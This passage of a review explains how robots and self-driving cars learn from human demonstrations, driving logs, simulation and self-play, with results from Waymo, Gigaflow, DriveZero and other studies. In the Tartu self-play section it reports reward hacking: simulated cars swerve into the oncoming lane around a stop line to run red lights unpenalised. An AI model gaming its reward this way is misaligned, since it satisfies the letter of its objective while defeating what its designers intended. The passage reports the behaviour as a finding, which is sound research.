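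Robots have less room for trial and error, because every attempt takes real time and can break things. Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, therefore tried to use every attempt, good or bad. Their $\pi^*_{0.6}$ is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. It first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of the particular task. Next, the robot attempted the task itself. An operator sometimes took over to correct it, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

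Using all of these attempts, a second network, called the value function, learned to predict how many steps remained before success, with a large penalty for attempts that would fail. Its predictions are used to give each stretch of movement a score, called the advantage. If the network predicts 40 remaining steps at one moment and 20 remaining steps ten steps later, the robot has saved ten steps, so the advantage is +10. If it still predicts 40, the robot has wasted ten steps, so the advantage is −10.

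Each recorded action then got a label for training, "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeded a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if not. The policy learned to imitate all the actions, with the label as part of its input. In use, the label is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that went well. Bad attempts still help because the network learns from them how the two kinds differ. The operators' corrections always got a positive label, on the assumption that they were good.

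On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Human corrections alone would probably not have achieved this. Amin and colleagues note that taking over from the robot is disruptive, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little for overall speed.

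The team wanted the robot to become faster and more reliable than a person steering it by remote control, but their experiments compared it with other robot policies, not with the operators. The results are good evidence that practice improves on imitation, but weaker evidence that the robot outperformed its best demonstrator, or even the average one.

### Running a copied policy faster

A robot can also work faster than its demonstrators without any practice. People who steer a robot remotely tend to move slowly, and a cloned policy copies their pace. But when its movements are played at several times the speed, the arm lags behind its commands and the cameras show positions that never occurred in training.

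In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed several parts of the system to prevent this. They trained the policy to predict where the arm actually went in the demonstrations, instead of where the operator told it to go, and used a stiffer controller to follow that path closely. The robot slows down for delicate actions, such as closing its gripper, and speeds up in between. While the network computes the next movements, the arm continues with the previous plan so that it doesn't stop and start.

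In simulation, the average time to lift an object successfully fell from 2.23 seconds to 0.61, and the robot still never failed. Fitting a square part required more precision, and there the robot was only 1.18 times as fast as the demonstrations. With real robots, the researchers made ten attempts at each of seven tasks. Successful attempts were between 1.76 and 3.26 times as fast as the demonstrations, and success rates ranged from 30% for folding cloth to 100% for a baking task. In total, SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts, compared with 34 for a policy that simply ran faster.

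The largest speed-up came in wiping a board, where SAIL succeeded seven times and the simpler method nine times. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller could not adapt to the constant contact with the board at high speed. The real-robot test also did not include the policy running at its original speed, so it is unclear how many failures the extra speed caused. When SAIL completes a task, it is faster than its demonstrators, which is useful in a factory but is only a narrow way of surpassing them.

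### What human recordings still add

These robot systems get their starting skill from human demonstrations, which are slow to collect because someone has to steer the robot. In *Hand2Robot*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether videos of people using their own hands could supply some of those demonstrations. Their software reconstructs the object's shape and movement, adjusts the estimated hand so that it touches the object without passing through it, and converts the result into movements for a robot hand. They trained policies for placing a vase, opening a box and inserting toast, and gave each policy 20 attempts per task.

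| Training data for each task | Average success |
|---|---|
| 20 robot demonstrations | 48.3% |
| 40 robot demonstrations | 60.0% |
| 60 robot demonstrations | 81.7% |
| 20 robot demonstrations and 50 hand videos | 55.0% |
| 20 robot demonstrations and 100 hand videos | 80.0% |
| 100 hand videos | 8.3% |

The 100 videos helped about as much as 40 extra robot demonstrations, but only when the policy also had some robot demonstrations. Adding the same videos lowered success from 48.3% to 18.3% when they were converted with a cruder method that tracked the hand and ignored the object. A hand that stops a centimetre short of the vase may look fine on video, but it teaches the robot to miss the vase.

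AI models can now produce some of the demonstrations too. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five human demonstrations of a task and let it control a robot directly. It stacked cups in eight out of ten attempts but closed a lid in only two. With short human demonstrations of how to correct a misaligned movement, it stacked the cups in all ten attempts and closed the lid in five.

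An attempt by GPT-6 Astra could take tens of minutes, which was too slow for everyday use, so the team used its successful attempts to train a faster policy. Training on 20 human demonstrations and 20 by GPT-6 Astra led to 41 successes in 80 attempts across four tasks, the same number as training on 40 human demonstrations. This doesn't show how much GPT-6 Astra's demonstrations helped, because a policy trained on only the 20 human ones might have done nearly as well.

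## What have recorded human drives taught self-driving cars?

Unlike a robot learning to fold laundry, a self-driving car can't fail many times while it practises on public roads. Developers have therefore relied heavily on recordings of people driving and on simulators built from those recordings.

### What a driving log contains

A log begins as raw data from a car's cameras, laser sensors and radar, along with the human driver's speed, steering and path. Software usually turns this into a simpler record of where the lanes run, what the traffic lights showed, and the position, size, direction and speed of each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that the sensors picked up. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, cut Waymo's logs into examples in which a network receives five seconds of this record and must predict how eight road users will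 move at once over the next eleven seconds.

Engineers use the same log in three ways. They use the driver's path as the actions for behavioural cloning, and other people's paths to train the car to predict what those around it will do. They can also turn the whole scene into a simulation for testing a new policy.

Other drivers on the road therefore provide training data too, without knowing it. To measure how useful that data is, Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks without the recording car's own path and then tested them on predicting that path. Ten miles of data on other road users improved the networks about as much as two or three miles of data that included the recording car's driver. All the data came from the same fleet, so footage from unrelated cars might be less useful.

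In the simplest simulations, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. If the test car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it. Newer simulators therefore include road users that react, often controlled by networks trained on the same logs. Some also generate the camera images. The British company Wayve trained its video model GAIA-1 (2023) on 4,700 hours of driving. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that its video models kept improving when trained repeatedly on the same 5,500 hours, so the amount of footage was not yet limiting them.

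### Nvidia's steering network

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) updated ALVINN's approach at Nvidia. They recorded about 72 hours of driving with three cameras behind the windscreen and trained a network of about 250,000 adjustable numbers to turn one image into a steering command. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and included extra examples of bends.

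Like Pomerleau, they added off-centre views with corrected steering, but they took some of these views directly from the left and right cameras. The network learned to pick out road edges even though steering was its only training signal.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road onto another. It also drove 10 miles of a divided highway without intervention. In simulated tests, the team assumed a person would need six seconds to take over, straighten the car and hand back control. With six seconds per intervention, 98% means 12 interventions an hour, so the network was still far worse than the people it had copied.

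### ChauffeurNet: adding the missing crashes

Two years later, Waymo tested whether a much larger log, about 60 days of continuous driving, would be enough (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018, *ChauffeurNet*). It also made the problem easier by giving the network a drawing of the scene from above, with boxes for vehicles, instead of camera images. Plain imitation still failed in simulation. For example, the car would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it when there was room to go around.

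Bansal and colleagues made three main changes. First, they moved the car in some recordings by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had been going. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, which the real drivers had never done. Second, they added penalties for overlapping another object or leaving the road, so the network could learn from these invented accidents. Third, they switched off the imitation score for a random half of the examples, so that only the penalties and similar terms guided the network on those examples.

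The team also hid the car's past path in half of the examples to reduce causal confusion. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down.

In 20 simulated tests that started the car off course before a bend, plain imitation never recovered and the full version always did. In another 20, with a parked car in the way, the full version collided in 10% of tests, while the other versions hit the car in about half. Some of these tests started so fast that even a perfect driver might have crashed. The full version also drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues wrote that it could not yet fully compete with conventional planning software.

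An open-loop test compares a system's choices with recorded human ones, while a closed-loop test lets the system act, so its actions affect what happens next. In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, plain imitation stayed closer to the human path than the full version did, even though it drove much worse in closed-loop tests.

### Combining imitation with a reward

ChauffeurNet learned from altered recordings, without any trial and error. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added reinforcement learning in a simulator built from over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their policy $\pi$ maximises

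$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The first part is the reward $R$ that the policy collects while driving in the simulator. The factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. The second part is the behavioural cloning score on the human log $D$, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Both parts guide the policy where the log has plenty of examples, but in situations that no driver got into, the policy relies mainly on the reward.

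The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and becomes negative as the car gets closer to either. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, the penalty is 0.6. The reward doesn't cover traffic rules, comfort or reaching a destination, because the team expected the policy to learn those from people.

Lu and colleagues tested the policies on ten-second segments, counting any collision or departure from the road as a failure. They sorted the segments by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. All the policies discussed below were trained on the hardest 10% of segments.

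| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper reports that the failure rate in the hardest segments fell by "over 38%", from 4.21% to 2.59%. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction is 55%. But over all segments, imitation practised in the simulator failed slightly less often than the combined method. The combined policy also covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, so some of its safety may have come from caution.

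The simulator may have made the combined policy look worse than it was. Other vehicles replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the policy's car, and in 15 of the 40 failures the team examined, one of them hit that car after it had left the human driver's path. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, which suggests that the human driving data contributed much that the simple reward did not.

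### More miles, lower error

If imitation fails where the log has too few examples, a bigger log might help. Baniodeh and colleagues had 5.6 million miles, all driven by Waymo's safety drivers, the employees who sit at the wheel of its test cars. As a quality measure, they left out every mile that a machine had driven or helped to drive. They trained 84 networks of different sizes and found that the prediction error followed

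$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty,$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that the error approaches. Part of the floor could be human unpredictability, which no amount of data removes. The team mainly suspects the limited data, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene.

Baniodeh and colleagues' results imply that the best use of ten times more computation is to train a network about 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. The researchers think this may be because most driving is uneventful, so collecting enough unusual moments takes a great many miles.

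Results from smaller studies differ on when extra recordings stop helping. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that behavioural cloning levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes. A reinforcement-learning policy that practised in a simulator with at most 10,000 scenes had much lower collision rates.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) used simulated routes and found that progress slowed after about 8,000 scenes for a planner that outputs a single path, but not for a diffusion planner, which can generate several different paths. One plausible explanation is that people can have more than one good option. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a planner that must output one path may average the two and aim at the obstacle, and more recordings of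 the same choice won't correct that.

### Does a better copy drive better?

ChauffeurNet's results suggest that closeness to the human path is a poor guide to driving ability, and later comparisons support this. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven systems. The system that stayed closest to the human path, with an average error of 0.73, had the second-worst driving score in a simulator. The system with the best driving score had an average error of 0.92. Overall, the two measures were not significantly related. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier network that received only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, and matched the best open-loop results on a popular test.

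An open-loop test can be more useful if it measures collisions, progress and whether the car stays on the road, instead of distance from the human path. Across eight systems, the ranking on such a score had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking in closed-loop driving. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety marks but came only fifth in the closed-loop test, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

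Baniodeh and colleagues, however, found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together as their networks grew. Both findings can be right, because they compared larger and smaller versions of one design, while Wang and colleagues compared different designs. A developer who enlarges a network can probably expect a lower prediction error to mean better driving, but prediction error is unreliable for choosing between two unrelated systems.

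Waymo's closed-loop test is also limited as a measure of whether machines surpass people. It counted a run as a failure if the car crashed or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A policy that improved on the human by getting through traffic much sooner could therefore fail. The test shows that a larger network imitates human drivers better when it controls the car, but it doesn't show whether the network drives better than the people it learned from.

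The policy did have one way to improve on individual drivers. At every step it generated 128 possible paths and chose one that was close to the others on average, with an adjustment for progress. This works like the vote among chess players, because it rarely picks an odd path that few drivers would take.

### Why serious crashes are missing from the log

According to Waymo, which publishes crash data for its driverless taxis and a human benchmark for the same areas, human drivers are involved in 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. That is one per 4.8 million miles. If Waymo's safety drivers crashed at this rate, the 5.6 million miles in the scaling study would contain

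$$5.6 \times 0.21 \approx 1.2$$

serious crashes. The same log is 447,000 hours long, or 1.6 billion seconds. If the decisive part of a crash lasts five seconds, about six of those seconds would show one. A network could get all six wrong with almost no effect on its average error.

Testing has the same problem. If a car is exactly as safe as the human benchmark, the chance that it drives $m$ million miles without a serious crash is $e^{-0.21m}$. This falls to 5% at about 14 million miles, so a company would need that many miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its car is safer than the benchmark by this measure. Some of that evidence may no longer apply after each change to the software.

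Developers respond by looking for the most useful recordings. Lu and colleagues cut plain cloning's failure rate on the hardest segments from 9.74% to 5.79% by training on 400,000 difficult segments instead of 6.4 million of all kinds. When they trained on only the hardest 1%, the rate rose to 7.66%, presumably because the network saw too little ordinary driving.

In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided a collection of recordings into groups, for example by city. They measured in small trials how quickly each group improved the driving score, then kept adding clips from the group with the largest expected gain. Their method matched the result of training on the full collection with 42% fewer clips, and needed up to about 80% fewer than some other selection methods.

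Picking better clips may not fix every problem. Jeon and colleagues tested whether the internal signals of trained policies predicted where nearby vehicles would go. In near-collisions, the policies often registered the critical vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the prediction inside the network, its planned path usually became safer. Policies also drove worse when the researchers removed some of the surrounding vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to rely on traffic that should not have affected their driving.

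### Human recordings in commercial systems

Tesla made recordings of human driving central to version 12 of its driver-assistance software. Its 2024 release notes describe a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Wayve also builds networks that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, and it uses recorded drives to train video models such as GAIA-1. In its published research, Waymo starts with human driving and then adds simulation and rewards.

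This evidence doesn't show how much of a commercial car's skill comes from recorded human driving. Its sensors, maps, simulated practice and hand-written safety checks may also matter, and a crash record measures the combined effect of all of these.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo has by far the most evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis, covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's summary, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

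Waymo has since updated the figures with the same methods. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had been in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so expected from the human benchmark. They had also been in 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

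| Type of crash with any reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

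The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Usually, the other vehicle hits the driverless car from behind, and the driverless car has limited ability to prevent this, for example at a red light. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for all US operators of automated cars, though most of the driverless cases were Waymo's. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind, whereas the two are equally common among human drivers.

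The human benchmark comes from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not apply the correction to serious crashes or crashes that set off airbags.

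Driverless cars' injury figures also look better because the cars often carry nobody who could be hurt. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes of comparable severity, this accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often someone was injured. Empty cars probably affect the airbag figure less, because a hard enough collision sets off airbags in the other vehicle too.

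Waymo produced these comparisons itself, so outside analyses matter. Jang reports that a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. This reduction is smaller than the ones Waymo reports for injuries, but it covers many minor crashes. It is still large, and it supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver where they operate.

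### Beating the average without a new skill

The average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* names distraction, fatigue, alcohol and slow reactions as significant causes of crashes. Suppose that people drive attentively for 90% of their miles and have one crash per million miles when they do. In the other 10%, they have ten. Their average is

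$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

crashes per million miles. A machine that always drove like the same people at their attentive best would have one, or 47% fewer, without being able to do anything that they can't. Like a low-temperature chess model, it would gain by leaving out the lapses.

Inattention probably does not cause 95% of serious crashes, so eliminating it probably could not explain a 95% reduction on its own. Waymo's cars can also watch every direction at once, which even an alert person cannot do. This is an advantage in sensing rather than judgement, and it would help even a policy that had learned every decision from people.

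Waymo's cars seem to have far lower injury claims than human drivers, even those in newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall, and 90% lower than for people driving the latest models, many of which can brake or steer to avoid a collision.

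These comparisons all use the average driver, who is not the same as the average person whose driving was recorded for training. Waymo's scaling study used recordings of its own safety drivers, who may well be more careful than the public, and the crash statistics do not compare its driverless cars with those safety drivers. There is also no public crash rate for the best human drivers. In simulated conflicts, Waymo compares its system with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a much harder standard. Waymo has no matching crash rate from real roads because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

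## Can a car learn to drive without human examples?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, and since 2025 several teams have tried something similar for driving. The learner practises in a simulator, often among copies of itself.

### Gigaflow: 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. It represents traffic as boxes moving on a map, without camera images. It runs 38,400 copies of this world at once, each with up to 150 road users, on eight maps with 136 km of road in total. It randomly stretches, slants and mirrors the maps for variety.

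Every road user, from lorries to pedestrians, gets a destination, and a single network with six million adjustable numbers controls them all. To control each one, the network receives that road user's state, the nearby lanes, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of other road users nearby, but not their destinations.

Agents earn reward for reaching their destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the middle of the lane, and lose it for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating or braking too sharply. Each agent has its own random weights for these rewards and penalties, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The policy has to cope with all of them, although the network receives only the weights of the agent it is controlling.

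A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, nearly 180 times the distance in Waymo's scaling study. The run amounts to about 9,500 years of driving and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Most of this driving is uneventful too, so the training program discards examples in which the action turned out about as well as the network predicted, which make up as much as 80% of the total.

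In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through. After 100 billion, every car merged.

The team tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has hand-designed hazards on simulated routes, while nuPlan and Waymax rebuild traffic scenes from real driving logs. The policy beat the best specialised system on all three. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

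In a longer simulation, agents averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for reference, a US average of about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. The two figures are not comparable, because every road user in the simulation was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, so the result shows that the copies drive safely around each other.

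### From exact positions to camera images

Gigaflow's agents are given the exact position of everything near them. *Pictura* (2026), which runs self-play from simplified camera-like views, notes that few if any on-board sensors could supply this information. But generating realistic images for billions of practice steps takes too long. Two other teams dealt with this in 2026 by training a "teacher" policy on exact positions, then using it to train a "student" that works from images.

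Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws vehicles as plain blocks and lanes as flat strips. They first trained a teacher for 25 billion steps using a version of Gigaflow's self-play. A student then learned through DAgger, with the teacher replacing the human contributor, who would not always be available. The student controlled every vehicle, and the teacher supplied the path it would have taken from each situation the student reached. In a comparison using a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from images to reach the same driving score.

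Finally, the team trained the student's vision on pairs of real photographs and matching block drawings, leaving the part that plans the path unchanged. They tested it on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark that uses realistic reconstructions of real streets. The student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a network of the same design that cloned human driving. With a simpler design that outputs only one path, the student scored 33.2 and the cloning network scored 20.7.

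The clone did better in HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision. It tended to drive fast and so outran them, while the self-play student gave way and often got stuck. When the clone crashed, it was travelling at 5.27 metres per second on average, compared with 1.95 for the student.

*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, also uses a teacher and a student, but by default its teacher does not use self-play. It controls one car in scenes taken from nuPlan, while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements or follow simple rules. Unless a crash or leaving the road ends the run, the reward at each step is

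$$g + \frac{1}{110}\,q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5 q_6,$$

where $g$ is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal. The six $q$ values, each between 0 and 1, score lane crossing, position in the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to a possible collision and speeding. Because the formula multiplies them, a car can't make up for speeding by being comfortable. If five values are 1 and the sixth is 0, the whole product is 0. A collision costs 1 point, and leaving the road costs at least 2.

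The student uses only camera input. It proposes 64 paths, and training moves the closest one towards the teacher's path. A separate part of the network learns to predict how a benchmark would score each proposal, and the car takes the path with the highest predicted score.

### Beating the recorded driver on a benchmark

The benchmark is NAVSIM, which also uses nuPlan's recordings. On its main test, called navtest, a system plans a path for the next four seconds, and software calculates what would happen if the car followed it. The score for each clip is

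$$N \times D \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}.$$

$N$ falls if the car causes a collision and $D$ is 0 if it leaves the road, so either failure can reduce the whole score to 0. $T$ measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, $P$ measures progress along the route, and $C$ measures comfort. NAVSIM averages the scores over all clips and multiplies by 100.

| Driver | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | Score |
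|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Teacher, exact positions | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| Student, cameras only | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

The student in the table trained on an extra 237,000 simulated scenes. Without them it scored 94.8, the same as the human.

The human drivers lost about 12.5 × 5/12 = 5.2 points on progress, which was nearly all they lost. The student beat them by covering more ground, even though it did worse on all three safety measures. Its collision score is equivalent to about eight collisions per 1,000 clips, while the human drivers had none. The Xiaomi team shows examples in which the human driver hesitates or stays stopped on an apparently clear road and the student drives on. The student's choice may often be better, but a driver can have a reason to wait that the recording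 doesn't capture.

The student was also trained to predict the parts of this score, which gave it an advantage over the human drivers, who were just driving. Navtest does not test how the system handles the consequences of its plan, because the system makes only one plan per clip and the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. On HUGSIM, where mistakes can build up, the same student completed 54.5% of the route on average, which was the best result in the comparison but far from competent human driving. *DriveZero* therefore outscored the average contributor on one measure, but navtest does not identify the best contributor or show that the car would crash less often than people do.

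The teacher also outscored the recorded drivers in all six nuPlan tests. Three of these tests are unfair to the recorded drivers because the other cars react to the car being tested, but a recorded path can't change in response. On the largest set of scenes, the recorded paths scored 93.53 when the other cars also followed the log, but 80.32 when they reacted.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of replacing the human paths with the teacher's. A student that copied human paths scored 93.92, and one that copied the teacher's paths for the same trips scored 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 only when the team also had the teacher produce paths to other destinations, such as a left turn where the driver had gone right. In this experiment, the teacher's paths were no better for training than the human ones. Its advantage was that it could supply these extra examples, which are missing from a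 log because it records only what the driver did.

### Why driving differs from chess

Two drivers who meet on the road can both arrive safely or both crash, and the outcome often depends on a shared convention. A chess program that finds the strongest moves doesn't need its opponent to cooperate, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

Two cars that meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise collide. Self-play could settle on either side. If it settles on the left, the simulated cars never crash and earn the maximum reward, so further practice does not reward switching to the right. The policy would fail only when a car using it met a human driver who keeps right.

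Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that a car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Engineers can add a reward term to discourage each such habit. By the team's count, Gigaflow needed nine separately tuned terms, while a chess program needs only the result of the game.

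### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to adapt Gigaflow's approach for a real car in the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained two policies on a detailed city map with 436 km of lanes. On three sets of CARLA routes, the policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99.

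The Tartu study is not a clean test of whether Gigaflow's results hold up. Its networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had 57 and 630 years of practice instead of 9,500. They had also never driven on CARLA's maps, which Gigaflow trained on. The study is most useful for its close look at individual failures.

The Tartu simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane going into the junction. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, go around the end of the line and drive through the red light without a penalty. This is reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in how the reward is defined. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team examined. The other 84% mostly involved cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation and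 the Tartu simulator did not.

The cars also ignored stop signs. The map did not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs, so the team had given no reward for stopping. In 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

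In another test, two copies of the policy approached a junction in Tartu, one on the main road and one on a side road with a yield line. They never collided in 63 trials, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, where a human driver would usually expect the other car to wait. Hiding the yield line changed who went first in only one trial. The copies had learned a way of deciding who goes first that had little to do with the traffic rules.

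Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too heavily on cooperation. In CARLA, a car would pull out to overtake despite an oncoming vehicle, and both would brake and stay there. The policy also responded to pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing, and when a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove through in front of them 15% of the time.

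A better-written penalty could close the loophole at traffic lights, but the team had not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded properly at a stop line. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human data this takes. Their reward is very simple: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They first train a clone on a small amount of human driving. Self-play then starts from scratch, with a penalty for behaving differently from the clone:

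$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the clone, $\pi$ is the policy in training, the average is over situations $\pi$ gets into, and $\lambda = 0.075$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at some junction the clone waits 90% of the time and goes 10%. If the policy does the same, the sum is zero. If the policy waits half the time, the sum is 0.37, and if it waits only 1% of the time, the sum is 3.8. The policy can still depart from the clone where the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

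Apart from a term that does not depend on $\pi$, this is the behavioural cloning loss with the clone's probabilities as the target. Training applies it in situations the policy itself reaches, so the clone's role is similar to the contributor's in DAgger.

The human data came from Waymo's logs, in which trained drivers steered the recording car. The team used 200 nine-second clips, 30 minutes in total. They tested the policies in 10,000 other scenes, where all other road users replayed their recorded movements. They then compared the policies with SMART, an imitation model trained on the full collection.

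| Training | Human driving copied | Collisions at fault | Left the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

Realism measures how closely driving statistics, such as speeds and distances to other vehicles, match recordings of human driving. More human data did not raise it further. The collisions the policy caused also became less severe, and the share with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

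Driving more like a human barely reduced the policy's reward. The policy reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in 96.8% of runs, compared with 96.7% for pure self-play. With only ten minutes of human data, the figure fell to 94.1%, probably because the clone was so poor. The policy trained with 30 minutes also left the road more than twice as often as pure self-play and averaged 6.4 seconds to finish, compared with 3.8. Pure self-play tends to rush because training discounts later rewards, whereas the human-guided policy kept a greater distance and waited for others. SMART was the most realistic of the three but caused more collisions than the human-guided policy.

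The clone trained on 30 minutes of human driving completed only 37% of its runs. Most of the policy's skill therefore came from self-play, while the human data helped determine which of several workable driving styles it adopted. The experiment does not show that the policy drives better than the people who supplied the 30 minutes of data.

The advantage over imitation also shrank in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where paths crossed most often, the better human-guided policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs, about the same as SMART's 2.7%. Collision rates depended on how the other cars behaved, too. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of tests with such traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when the other cars were copies of the policy.

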